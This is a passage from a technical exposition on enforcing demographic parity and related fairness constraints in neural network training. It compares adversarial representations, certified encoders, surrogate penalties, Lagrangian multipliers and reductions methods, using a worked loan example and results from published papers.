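The proof is short. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of each group who would repay, and let $r$ be the approval rate, which demographic parity makes the same for both. A lender who made no mistakes in group A would approve exactly $p_A$ of it. Each mistake changes the number of approvals by one, so the error rate in group A is at least $|p_A-r|$. Likewise, the error rate in group B is at least $|p_B-r|$. The distances from $r$ to two points add up to at least the distance between the points, so

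$$\text{err}_A+\text{err}_B\;\ge\;|p_A-r|+|p_B-r|\;\ge\;|p_A-p_B|.$$

In the loan example, 62.5% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, so the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 12.5 points. At least one must therefore be 6.25% or more. If the constraint allows a gap of $\varepsilon$, the minimum sum falls by $\varepsilon$, so a tolerance of 5 points lowers it to 7.5 points.

The bound doesn't determine which group the errors fall in. A lender with perfect foresight could approve 62.5% of both groups by making no mistakes in group A and lending to 25 defaulters in group B, who make up 2.5% of all applicants. Approving 50% of both groups would mean refusing 100 repayers in group A, or 10% of all applicants. Minimising total error therefore puts every mistake in the smaller group.

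The bound may not matter for a less accurate lender. The lender in the example makes errors on 25% of group A and 30% of group B, a sum of 55 points. If it could identify and approve 40 more applicants in group B who would repay, demographic parity would hold and group B's error rate would fall to 10%. The theorem rules out a perfect lender with equal approval rates, but it doesn't show that this lender must become less accurate to reach parity.

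Zhao and Gordon's own experiment leaves similar room. They used US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000, which was true of 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women. They varied the weight on the adversary.

| Adversary's weight | Demographic parity gap | Sum of the two error rates | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 27.5 points | 15.7% |
| 0.1 | 19.0 points | 27.8 points | 15.9% |
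| 1 | 11.3 points | 28.6 points | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 29.5 points | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 36.0 points | 20.1% |

Most of the gap disappeared, with about one extra error per hundred people. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 removed only another 0.4 points and added 3.5 more errors per hundred. At a weight of 50, the bound is 16.9 points, less than half the actual sum, so the theorem accounts for only part of the errors.

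Hiding group membership also does not always make error rates equal. In the census experiment, the groups' error rates differed by 11.5 points without an adversary and by 11.2 with the adversary at its largest weight. Zhao and Gordon prove that the difference must be small if the groups' representations match, labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) presents equal error rates as an alternative goal, which a perfect predictor can meet even when base rates differ.

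Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, found that training a face recognition system to hide gender could widen or narrow the accuracy gap between men and women. Their original network identified 94.1% of men's test images and 89.5% of women's, a gap of 4.6 points. They then trained an additional network to hide gender from a discriminator, whose accuracy fell from 97% to chance level. When this training altered the features of women's images, the accuracy gap grew to 8.4 points. When it altered men's, the gap shrank to 1.8 points, but accuracy fell to 87.7% for men and 85.9% for women. They conclude that the final features were independent of gender, but a discriminator at chance level is weak evidence for that, given Elazar and Goldberg's results.

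### Representations with a certificate

To guarantee that group membership can't be recovered from a representation, a data owner has to bound the success of the best possible adversary, which is intractable when the representation can be any list of numbers. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) solves this by restricting the encoder, which sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. No classifier can distinguish people within a cell, so the best adversary predicts whichever group is over-represented there, and anyone can work out its success by counting the members of each group in each cell.

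Suppose the lender released only whether an applicant's income was high or low. In the earlier example, 68.75% of group A and 40% of group B had high incomes, so no classifier that uses only these two cells can have a demographic parity gap above 28.75 points on this sample. To bound the gap in the population, the lender has to add a margin for sampling error. An ordinary one-sided 95% margin would raise the limit to about 35 points. FARE's procedure is more elaborate because it has to cover many cells at once, but it also gives a limit that holds with 95% confidence for every classifier that uses only the representation. A vendor who also has the original records can exceed this limit.

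FARE's encoder is a decision tree, which splits people by one feature at a time and favours splits that separate the labels but mix the groups. A neural network can then be trained on the tree's cells. On a health dataset, one such network had an accuracy of 79.3%, a measured gap of 26.2 points and a certificate of 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the certificate.

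The restriction discards information, and FARE's best accuracy was up to 1.5 points below that of classifiers using the original data. The certificates can also be too loose to be useful. When Jovanović and colleagues reused representations for five new prediction tasks and required a measured gap of at most 20 points, the certificates ranged from 48 to 73 points. With a limit of 5 points, three of the five certificates fell to 12 points, but accuracy dropped further. A lender can get a guarantee this way, but a guarantee of 5 points may require a representation that contains little information about repayment.

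### Equal means inside a graph network

In *FairProp*, Kariotakis and Konar (2026) enforce a weaker property than hiding the group completely, but they enforce it exactly. They work with graph neural networks, which make predictions about people who are linked to one another, for example as friends. Each layer mixes a person's representation with those of their neighbours. Since people often link to others in their own group, this mixing can make the group easier to detect.

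After every mixing step, FairProp shifts each representation $h_v$ by the difference between the overall mean and the mean of that person's group:

$$h_v^{*}=h_v+\bar h-\bar h_{\text{group}(v)}.$$

All group means are then identical. This projection is the smallest change that makes them equal, and it needs no adversary or penalty weight. It does require each person's group label, so the network has to use the attribute to become less sensitive to it.

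If the final output is a weighted sum of the representation, groups with the same mean representation also get the same average prediction. In the regression experiments, the gap in average predictions was therefore zero on all three datasets. The error hardly changed on two of them but rose from 0.404 to 0.481 on the third, a credit dataset. FnRGNN, a 2025 method designed for this task, left small gaps on all three.

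For yes-or-no decisions, demographic parity gaps across four datasets fell from between 3.5 and 18.4 points to between 0.2 and 3.5, while accuracy dropped by at most 0.4 points. The largest remaining gap was on data about reoffending, where FairGP, another 2025 method, was more accurate (68.0% against 66.8%) but had a gap of 6.4 points.

The earlier example with logits of (1, 1, 1, −3) and (−1, −1, −1, 3) shows why a gap can remain. Both groups already average 0, so the shift would change nothing, and approval rates at a threshold of 0 would still be 75% and 25%. An attacker could identify everyone's group, because the two groups have no value in common. Kariotakis and Konar's theory is consistent with this, because their bound for classification includes a term for the spread within each group, which equalizing the means does not change. The bound also applies to average predicted probabilities,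 not to decisions.

In a link prediction task, adding a penalty to shrink the spread as well brought the gap to zero. By then, however, the network could no longer predict links well, because the penalty had pushed everyone towards the same representation.

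## Why does a fairness penalty in the loss not enforce the constraint?

Adversarial training reduces the group gap indirectly, through a second network. A lender who knows which gap matters can instead add it to the loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,|\hat g(\theta)|.$$

Here $\hat g$ is an estimate of the gap and $\lambda$ is a weight the lender picks before training. Some methods square the gap instead of taking its absolute value. Both versions are soft penalties, and neither includes the tolerance $\varepsilon$. A network can minimise this sum and still break the constraint, because $\hat g$ is usually not the gap in decisions, $\lambda$ does not set a tolerance, and training estimates $\hat g$ from small batches.

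### Surrogates for the decision gap

An approval rate changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold, and then it jumps. A tiny change in the parameters usually moves no one across, so the gradient of the rate is zero. Gradient descent can't use such a function, so training uses a surrogate instead.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, proposed the covariance between group and score:

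$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,s_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, $\bar z$ is the share of people in group A, and $s_i$ is the signed distance from the decision boundary, which plays the role of the score. They designed it for logistic regression and support vector machines, where it keeps the training problem convex, so that every local minimum is a global one. They describe it as a proxy for the ratio of approval rates.

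The covariance equals the gap in average scores times the product of the two groups' shares of the data (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the loan applicants). So it can be zero while approval rates differ by 50 points, as in the earlier example with equal average logits. Equal approval rates also don't guarantee a covariance near zero, even in a large sample, contrary to what Zafar and colleagues state. If half of group A has a logit of 3, half of group B has a logit of 1 and everyone else has −1, both approval rates are 50%, but the average logits are 1 and 0.

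Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, showed that this surrogate can fail badly. Adding the same number to every score leaves the surrogate unchanged, although it can change who gets a loan. They also found that flexible models can satisfy the surrogate with very little effect on decisions. Suppose the average logit is 1 in group A and 0 in group B, which has 200 members. A flexible network can close this gap by adding 20 to the logits of ten people in group B who repay their loans and whom the lender already approves. This changes no decisions and slightly lowers the ordinary loss.

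In one test, they used 38 recorded attributes of celebrity photographs to predict whether the person was smiling, with sex as the group attribute. They compared a linear model with a more flexible kernel model, which scores a photograph by its similarity to training examples.

| Model and method | Gap in average scores | Gap in decisions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no fairness term | 0.51 | 25 points | 16% |
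| Linear, covariance required to be zero | 0.02 | 21 points | 16% |
| Linear, SearchFair | 0.42 | 2 points | 19% |
| Kernel, no fairness term | 0.46 | 20 points | 15% |
| Kernel, covariance required to be zero | 0.02 | 17 points | 15% |
| Kernel, SearchFair | 0.38 | 1 point | 17% |

The covariance constraint removed nearly all of the gap in average scores but only 3 or 4 points of the gap in decisions. SearchFair, the method proposed in the same paper, did the opposite. On two other datasets, the covariance constraint gave reasonable results with a linear model and much worse ones with the kernel. These models were not neural networks, but the loophole depends on flexibility, and neural networks are very flexible.

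Other early surrogates did not solve the problem. The convex-concave surrogate replaces each score $s$ with $\min(0,s)$, so raising the scores of approved applicants no longer closes the surrogate gap. But training can still close it by lowering the scores of people in group A whom the lender already refuses. Another method constrains both an upper and a lower bound on the true gap. On Lohaus and colleagues' toy data, no model satisfied both bounds unless the permitted gap was above 1.13, which is more than the maximum possible gap in approval rates of 1.

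### Surrogates closer to the step

More recent surrogates approximate the jump from refusal to approval. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) uses $\tanh(c\max(0,s))$, which is 0 for refused applicants and rises towards 1 for approved ones. A larger $c$ gives a closer fit but worse gradients. The function is also flat below the threshold, so refused applicants contribute nothing to the gradient.

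In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attribute much of the error to people whose scores lie far from the threshold. These people made up 7.6% of a census dataset, 5.1% of the COMPAS data and 0.8% of a bank marketing dataset, and the model approved almost all of them. With an unbounded surrogate, each of them can count as much as many people closer to the threshold. Yao and colleagues instead use the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-ws})$, which stays between 0 and 1 and approaches the step function as $w$ grows.

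With a bounded surrogate, a small surrogate gap does limit the gap in decisions. Suppose every refused applicant has a surrogate value of at most $\gamma$ and every approved applicant has at least $1-\gamma$. Replacing surrogate values with decisions then raises group A's average by at most $\gamma$ times its approval rate, and lowers group B's by at most $\gamma$ times its refusal rate. If the surrogate gap is at most $\varepsilon$, it follows that

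$$\text{gap in decisions}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon+\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ both at 0.05, the gap in decisions is guaranteed to be at most 10.5 percentage points, about twice the tolerance. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) gives the bound as $\varepsilon+\gamma$, which is slightly too small. For example, if everyone in group A has a surrogate value of 0.9 and everyone in group B has 0.1, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.1. Their sum is 0.9, but the gap in decisions is 1.

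Khatti and colleagues tested two bounded surrogates on census data, using a network with two hidden layers, and on law school data, using a linear one. They required the ratio of approval rates to reach a chosen level. The ratio fell far short of this target with the plain sigmoid but nearly met it with their own "smoothed step", a ramp from 0 to 1 with rounded corners. When they multiplied the input of either function by 50, the ratio in decisions closely matched the target.

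The plain sigmoid probably fails because its inputs are too small. These networks output probabilities, so with a threshold of 0.5 every prediction is within 0.5 of the threshold, and the sigmoid ranges only from 0.38 to 0.62. The ratio of two groups' average sigmoid values is therefore at least about 0.61 for any network, so requiring a ratio of 0.6 would have no effect. Scaling the inputs by 50 fixes this but concentrates the gradient near the threshold, with a slope of 12.5 at a predicted probability of 0.5 and about 0.002 at 0.7. Khatti and colleagues report no trouble training with the scaled sigmoid, but they imposed hard constraints with a specialised solver rather than using a penalty.

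### A poor measure can still steer

A surrogate that measures the gap badly may still push decisions in the right direction, and SearchFair relies on this. Lohaus and colleagues add a surrogate to the loss without taking its absolute value, so increasing its weight moves the model from favouring one group to favouring the other. They proved that the true gap changes continuously with the weight, so it passes through zero at some weight in between. SearchFair finds that weight by binary search. In each round, it trains a model, measures the gap by counting the model's decisions, and keeps the half of the interval in which the gap changes sign. Ten rounds were enough in their experiments.

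The proof applies only to strongly convex training problems, which have a single best model for each penalty weight. It doesn't cover neural networks, where a small change in the penalty weight can lead training to a very different solution. It also doesn't guarantee accuracy. On the census data, every method that reached demographic parity produced a model that gave nearly everyone the same answer.

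Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, work out when steering gives the right decisions. One of their cases is the logistic loss plus the covariance term of Zafar and colleagues. Let $p$ be an applicant's probability of repaying and $q$ the probability, judging from the features, that the applicant belongs to group A. The best score under this loss is positive exactly when

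$$p-\lambda\,(q-0.8)>\tfrac12,$$

where 0.8 is group A's share of the applicants. Minimising a weighted sum of the error rate and the signed gap in actual approval rates leads to the same rule. With $\lambda=0.2$, the lender approves an applicant with $q=0.3$ if the probability of repaying is above 40%, and an applicant with $q=0.95$ if it is above 53%.

This doesn't contradict Lohaus and colleagues, who required the surrogate to be zero. Under Song and colleagues' conditions, the surrogate may be far from zero while the decisions are optimal for that weight. But those conditions are strict. The model must be able to represent any function and must minimise the loss over the whole population. The weight must also keep the left-hand side of the rule between 0 and 1 for everyone, because otherwise training can keep lowering the loss by pushing someone's score towards infinity. A single type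 of applicant with $p=0.95$ and $q=0.3$ limits $\lambda$ to 0.1. In Song and colleagues' simulation, the limit was 1.18, and the results worsened steeply above it.

### A weight is not a tolerance

Even with a perfect surrogate, the lender would have to translate "at most 5 points" into a value of $\lambda$. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements, and give an example in which no penalty weight works. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le\varepsilon$. Since $\cos x$ falls and $\sin x$ rises over this range, the solution is the largest permitted value, $x=\arcsin\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, that is $\pi/6$, where $\cos x$ is about 0.87.

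The penalised version minimises $\cos x+c\sin x$. Its second derivative, $-\cos x-c\sin x$, is negative, so the curve bends downwards everywhere and its lowest point must be at one end. The sum is 1 at $x=0$ and $c$ at $x=\pi/2$, so any weight below 1 gives $x=\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1 and the constraint fails, while any weight above 1 gives $x=0$, which satisfies the constraint but has the worst possible objective. The Lagrange multiplier at the constrained solution, $x=\pi/6$, is 0.58, but fixing the weight at 0.58 makes the sum highest at that point.

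A lender may find that no penalty weight selects the network it wants. Suppose training can produce three networks, with error rates of 25%, 29% and 30% and gaps between groups of 20, 5 and 0 points. If the lender tolerates a gap of up to 5 points, the second network is best. The second has a lower penalized loss than the first only if the weight per point of gap exceeds about 0.27, and a lower one than the third only if the weight is below 0.2. A suitable weight does exist if the loss and the constraint are both convex in the parameters and the problem has a Lagrange multiplier, but neural networks rarely meet the convexity condition.

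Training can treat the penalty weight as a Lagrange multiplier instead of fixing it, raising it while the constraint is violated and lowering it when the constraint is met with room to spare. In the cosine example, plain updates oscillate or get stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues damped the updates by making the weight respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated past ones. The damped version reached $\arcsin\varepsilon$ at every tolerance they tried.

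They then compared the two approaches on a simple classifier with 400 data points, half in each class. The constraint required the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values as fixed weights and as step sizes for the multiplier.

| Setting | Average probability of class 0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| Fixed weight 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
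| Fixed weight 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.3% |
| Multiplier, step size 0.001 | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| Multiplier, the 15 largest step sizes | 69.9–70.0% | 84.3% |

None of the 20 penalty weights came within a point of the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The other five step sizes were too small for the multiplier to grow in the time available. The experiment shows that penalty weights are hard to tune, but it does not rule out that one would work. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the weights on the grid, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. The 10-point difference in accuracy is also between a model at the target and one that overshot it by 5 points.

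Finding a suitable penalty weight can take many training runs. In another of their experiments, it took seven full runs to find a weight that brought the share of active connections in a network within one percentage point of the target of about half. When Khatti and colleagues used a penalty alone on the law school data, raising its weight did not always reduce unfairness, which they attribute to the training problem becoming harder to solve.

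The result also depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose that near parity the average loss falls by $k$ for each unit of gap $g$ that remains. Minimising $-kg+\lambda g^2$ gives $g=k/(2\lambda)$, so a squared penalty never fully closes the gap, and halving the gap requires doubling $\lambda$. An absolute-value penalty has no effect while $\lambda$ is below $k$ and removes the whole gap once $\lambda$ is above it. Neither penalty includes the 5-point tolerance. A penalty on only the part of the gap above $\varepsilon$ does include it, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt such methods from their criticism.

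They also object that a weight makes it easy to relax the requirement without anyone noticing. If the lender changes the tolerance from 5 points to 10, anyone can see that the requirement is weaker. Halving $\lambda$ may have the same effect but looks like routine tuning. Kliachkin and colleagues similarly describe a penalty's trade-off between accuracy and fairness as opaque.

### Noise from small batches

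Training usually estimates the gap from a mini-batch. Suppose the lender approves exactly half of each group, so the true gap is zero. In a batch with 16 people from group A and 4 from group B, the absolute gap is still 22.5 points on average, because chance differences in either direction count as positive and don't cancel. With 800 and 200 people, the average is still about 3 points.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that several common measures of differences between groups are biased upwards for this reason, especially when some groups are small. They studied evaluation, but the problem carries over to training. Stochastic gradient descent tolerates noisy gradients as long as they are right on average. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that a fairness penalty computed from a sample is biased, which suggests that its gradients are too.

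For a squared penalty on average predicted probabilities, the bias has a simple form. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the variances of the probabilities within each group, and a batch contains $n_A$ and $n_B$ people, then

$$E[\hat g^2]=g^2+\frac{v_A}{n_A}+\frac{v_B}{n_B}.$$

The two extra terms penalise differences in score between people in the same group. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 in both groups and a batch contains 16 people from group A and 4 from group B, these terms add as much to the penalty as a true gap of 14 points would. Four-fifths of this comes from group B, so training pushes the model towards giving everyone in the smaller group a similar score, whether or not they would repay.

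Larger batches reduce the problem. *fairret* (2023) found that the average penalty over batches of about 1,024 people closely matched the value for all 39,133, while very small batches made it "mostly meaningless". The paper's experiments used batches of 4,096. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) compared several methods on census data with batches of 2 and 8. Most did worse than with the full dataset, but the paper's own method, which uses unbiased gradient estimates, kept its performance. Khatti and colleagues show that drawing a fixed number of people from each group makes the gradient of the signed surrogate gap unbiased. This isn't enough to remove the bias for a squared penalty, because its gradient multiplies two noisy estimates from the same batch.

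### When a penalty is good enough

Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to requirements with a definite threshold. If a lender wants a smaller gap but has no particular number in mind, a hard constraint requires an arbitrary threshold, and a penalty describes the aim better. A penalty also works with ordinary training software and needs no multiplier, damping or special solver. Constrained training of a neural network can oscillate or diverge, and it has to estimate the gap from noisy batches, as a penalty does. Under either approach, a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new people.

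A lender who does have a threshold can still use a penalty by training with several weights and checking the decisions each time. Troxell and colleagues did something similar in one experiment, retraining the penalty baseline over a grid of weights and keeping the smallest weight that satisfied the constraint. Lohaus and colleagues found that even the covariance methods tended to become fairer when they chose the training settings by the measured gap in decisions. They disliked this solution because it leaves unclear whether the surrogate or the choice of settings made the model fair. This uncertainty matters for judging a surrogate, but it matters less to a lender who needs one acceptable model, can do the extra training runs, and checks the chosen model on people whose data was not used in the search.

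## Do constrained training methods guarantee more than penalties?

A lender using a fixed penalty may have to retrain the network repeatedly to find a suitable penalty weight, whereas constrained training methods adjust the weight during training. Some of these methods have theorems that fixed penalties lack, but the theorems assume a near-perfect optimiser and apply to a random mixture of networks. For a single neural network trained by gradient descent, no method of this kind guarantees in general that the constraint will hold, even on the training data.

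### The Lagrangian as a game

Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss, $g(\theta)$ the group gap and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. The constrained problem is equivalent to

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;L(\theta)+\lambda\,\big(g(\theta)-\varepsilon\big).$$

This is a game in which one player chooses the network's parameters to make the sum small, and the other chooses the multiplier $\lambda$ to make it large. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the second player can raise the sum without limit by increasing $\lambda$, so the first has to meet the constraint. If the gap is below the tolerance, the second player's best choice is $\lambda = 0$.

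The simplest algorithm, which Ramirez and colleagues use as their illustration, alternates two steps. The first adds $\eta_\lambda(g-\varepsilon)$ to the multiplier, setting it to zero if the result is negative. The second takes a gradient step on the loss with the current multiplier as the penalty weight. Setting $\eta_\lambda=0$ gives a fixed penalty.

Suppose the lender can adjust the gap $g$ directly and the loss is $(g-0.20)^2$, so the gap would be 20 points without a constraint. The tolerance is 5 points, the multiplier starts at 0, and the step sizes are 1 for the multiplier and 0.2 for the gap. The gap initially exceeds the tolerance by 0.15, so the multiplier rises to 0.15. The loss has zero slope at $g = 0.20$, so the slope of the whole sum equals the multiplier, and the gap falls by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, or 3 points.

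| Update | Gap before | New multiplier | Slope of the sum | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 points | 0.150 | 0.150 | 17.0 points |
| 2 | 17.0 points | 0.270 | 0.210 | 12.8 points |
| 3 | 12.8 points | 0.348 | 0.204 | 8.7 points |

The gap then overshoots to about 2.5 points, which brings the multiplier back down. The gap settles at 5 points and the multiplier at 0.3, a value the lender didn't have to guess.

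Constrained runs took only about 5% and 2% longer than penalised ones in two timing tests by Ramirez and colleagues. They add that a multiplier that keeps growing often means the constraint can't be met.

### Multipliers in neural networks

*FNNC* (Padala and Gujar, 2018) applied this scheme to networks with two hidden layers, taking one gradient step on the parameters and one on the multiplier for every mini-batch. It used batches of 500 or 1,000 people to get usable estimates of the gap. Its constraint compares average predicted probabilities, which are a surrogate for decisions, although the paper presents the method as needing no surrogates. Its printed formula for equalized odds divides each group's false positives by the size of the whole group instead of by its number of negatives. In the loan data, a false positive rate of 10% in both groups would then count as a gap of 1.25 percentage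 points.

Padala and Gujar expect training to reach only a local minimum, and they don't prove that the alternating steps reach even that. Their theorems bound the sampling error, which is the difference between the average gap over the training batches and the expected gap on new ones.

*Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2020) updates the multipliers once per epoch. It requires average outputs to be equal across groups, then measures the gap between groups in actual decisions. The table gives accuracy and that gap.

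| Data and group attribute | No constraint | Weight fixed at 1 | Learned multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, race | 84.2%, 18.5 points | 83.3%, 6.3 points | 83.4%, 5.5 points |
| Credit default, gender | 81.6%, 1.6 points | 81.8%, 2.2 points | 81.7%, 1.0 points |
| Bank marketing, age | 82.6%, 44.7 points | 77.4%, 45.2 points | 81.4%, 12.2 points |

The learned multiplier gave a smaller gap than the fixed weight on all three datasets, and a much smaller one on the bank data. However, a single untuned weight is a weak baseline, and a gap of 12 points is still far from the equality the constraint required.

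### Why the theorems are about mixtures

The trace above settles because its loss is convex. In the last section's non-convex example, training could produce three networks: one with 25% error and a 20-point gap, one with 29% error and a 5-point gap, and one with 30% error and no gap. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lender wants the network with 29% error, but no penalty weight would lead training to select it.

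A changing multiplier doesn't select it either. When the multiplier is below 0.25 points of error per point of gap, the best choice is the network with the 20-point gap, and above 0.25 it is the network with no gap. Choosing the network with the 20-point gap raises the multiplier, because that gap exceeds the tolerance by 15 points. Choosing the network with no gap lowers the multiplier by a third as much, because that network is 5 points inside the tolerance. The game therefore never converges, and in the long run it selects the network with no gap three times as often as the other.

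The lender can meet the constraint in expectation by using those frequencies as probabilities and drawing a network at random for each applicant. If it uses the unfair network a quarter of the time, the expected gap is exactly 5 points and the expected error is 28.75%, slightly better than the 29% of the single network that meets the constraint.

This works in general because expected errors and expected approval rates are linear in the mixture's probabilities, so the game over mixtures has an equilibrium even when the game over single networks has none. But the guarantee applies only to the mixture as a whole. If the lender draws one network and uses it for everybody, it has a one-in-four chance of a 20-point gap. If it draws a new network for each applicant, two identical applicants can get different decisions.

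### Reducing the problem to weighted classification

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns the game into a series of weighted classification problems. For demographic parity, the multipliers change the loss for approving an applicant by $\delta_A$ or $\delta_B$, depending on the applicant's group. In the loan data, where 80% of applicants are in group A, $0.8\,\delta_A+0.2\,\delta_B=0$, so if $\delta_A$ is 0.1, $\delta_B$ is −0.4.

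| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Label and weight for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repays | 0.1 | 1 | approve, 0.9 |
| A, defaults | 1.1 | 0 | refuse, 1.1 |
| B, repays | −0.4 | 1 | approve, 1.4 |
| B, defaults | 0.6 | 0 | refuse, 0.6 |

Reweighing uses similar weights but computes them only once, from the data. Here, each round trains a classifier, counts its decisions, and adds each constraint's violation to that constraint's running total. The next multipliers are proportional to the exponentials of these totals and sum to at most $C$. The output is a mixture of the classifiers from all rounds.

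The theorems assume that every round finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error. Under this assumption, after enough rounds neither player can gain more than a chosen amount $\nu$ by changing strategy. The mixture's error is then at most $2\nu$ above that of the best mixture that meets the constraints, and the mixture exceeds each constraint's limit by at most $(1+2\nu)/C$. Both bounds also include a sampling-error term, which shrinks as the data grows if the family of classifiers is not too complex.

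With $C=20$ and $\nu=0.05$, the constraint term is 5.5 points, and the worst-case bound for demographic parity is about 4 million rounds. The algorithm checks its progress and can stop much sooner.

The tolerance must also be set carefully because it limits how far each group's approval rate can be from the overall rate. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) warns users of one software version that the gap between two groups can therefore be up to twice the tolerance. The factor of two applies to groups of equal size. The loan applicants' groups are unequal, so a tolerance of 5 points allows a gap of up to 6.25 points.

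The assumption of exact solutions is a problem for neural networks because gradient training doesn't ensure them. Another problem arises when a network can fit every training label. As with reweighing, weights like 0.6 and 1.4 leave its training gap at 12.5 points, so the multipliers grow until $\delta_B$ passes −1. Approving a defaulter in group B then adds less to the training loss than refusing one, so the label flips and the next network approves everybody in group B. The mixture has to use such a network about 15% of the time to bring the gap down to 5 points. This meets the constraint in training, but only by randomly approving loans for people who will default.

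Agarwal and colleagues tested their method with logistic regression and boosted decision trees, not neural networks. On four datasets, it generally matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and post-processing. For large networks, storing the models from every round is a burden, and *FIFA* (2022) notes that practitioners prefer Agarwal and colleagues' alternative, grid search. Grid search trains one classifier for each multiplier value on a grid and keeps the one with the best trade-off. Agarwal and colleagues found that it sometimes did not reach the smallest gaps on the training data but closely matched the mixture on test data. However, the lender is again trying a list of weights, and the grid becomes impractical with more groups, since four groups require three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

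### Surrogates for gradients, true rates for multipliers

Gradient descent needs a smooth constraint, but the multiplier update needs only the constraint's current value, which the lender can get by counting decisions. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, built the proxy-Lagrangian on this observation. The parameters follow the gradient of a surrogate, while the multipliers are updated using the true rates. If the surrogate gap is within the limit but the gap in actual decisions is 10 points, the multiplier keeps rising.

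The two players now have different objectives, so the usual theory of zero-sum games no longer applies. Cotter and colleagues prove a replacement under several assumptions:

- An inner optimiser finds parameters whose weighted sum of loss and surrogates is within a small error of the global minimum.
- Each surrogate is at least as large as the true constraint function it replaces.
- The multiplier updates have low "swap regret", meaning that no fixed rule for replacing each multiplier setting with another would have done much better in hindsight.
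- Some network satisfies the surrogate constraints with room to spare.

Under these assumptions, a mixture of the networks produced during training nearly satisfies the true constraints in expectation. But the mixture is only guaranteed to be nearly as accurate as the best network that satisfies the surrogate constraints, which may be much stricter than the true ones.

Cotter and colleagues also show how to use fewer networks in the mixture. Once the lender has measured every saved network's loss and violations, a linear program can find the best probabilities, and with $m$ constraints the resulting mixture needs at most $m+1$ networks. In the earlier example, one constraint required two networks, which fits this limit.

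The experiments used ordinary gradient training instead of the ideal optimiser, so the theorems no longer apply. One experiment trained a network with 10 hidden units on the COMPAS data, with constraints for Black, white, male and female defendants. Among people who reoffended, each group's rate of positive predictions could exceed the overall rate by at most 5 points. The table shows how far the worst group exceeded this limit.

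| Method | Test error | Excess in training | Excess on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 31.1% | 11.5 points | 10.8 points |
| Surrogate for both players, last network | 32.3% | 12.8 points | 10.0 points |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, all networks mixed | 32.2% | 2.6 points | 5.5 points |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, shrunken mixture | 31.7% | 0.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, last network | 31.6% | 4.1 points | 4.8 points |
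| Simpler variant, best single network | 31.0% | −0.7 points | −0.9 points |

Measuring the true rates clearly helped, since using a surrogate for both players left the violation about as large as with no constraint. The shrunken mixture met the limit in training, whereas the last network did not. But the best result came from a single network trained with a simpler multiplier update, for which Cotter and colleagues have no theorem. (They chose this network from all those saved during training, by its error and violation on the training data.)

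The theoretically favoured method also did badly with a linear model on census income data. Its shrunken mixture exceeded the limit by 1.8 points on the training data and by 5.6 points on the test data, as much as a model trained with no constraint.

### A benchmark on census data

Kliachkin and colleagues compared several constrained algorithms on neural networks. Their first task was to predict whether people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000, using 17,917 census records. The groups were white people, 30.8% of whom earned that much, and everyone else, 20.7% of whom did. The network had two hidden layers and did not receive race as an input. The constraint allowed the two groups' average losses to differ by at most 0.005.

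They tested four algorithms:

- The augmented Lagrangian adds a squared penalty on the violation to the ordinary Lagrangian, which damps oscillation.
- A smoothed version also discourages the parameters from moving far from their recent average.
- Switching subgradient takes a step to reduce the loss if the measured violation is small, and otherwise a step to reduce the violation.
- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at every step to choose a direction.

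The table gives test averages over 10 runs, and lower is better in every column. Independence measures how far the groups' approval rates are from their mean. With two groups, the paper's formula makes this half the demographic parity gap. Separation does the same for true and false positive rates. Sufficiency compares how often people in each group with the same prediction turn out to be high earners.

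| Method | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
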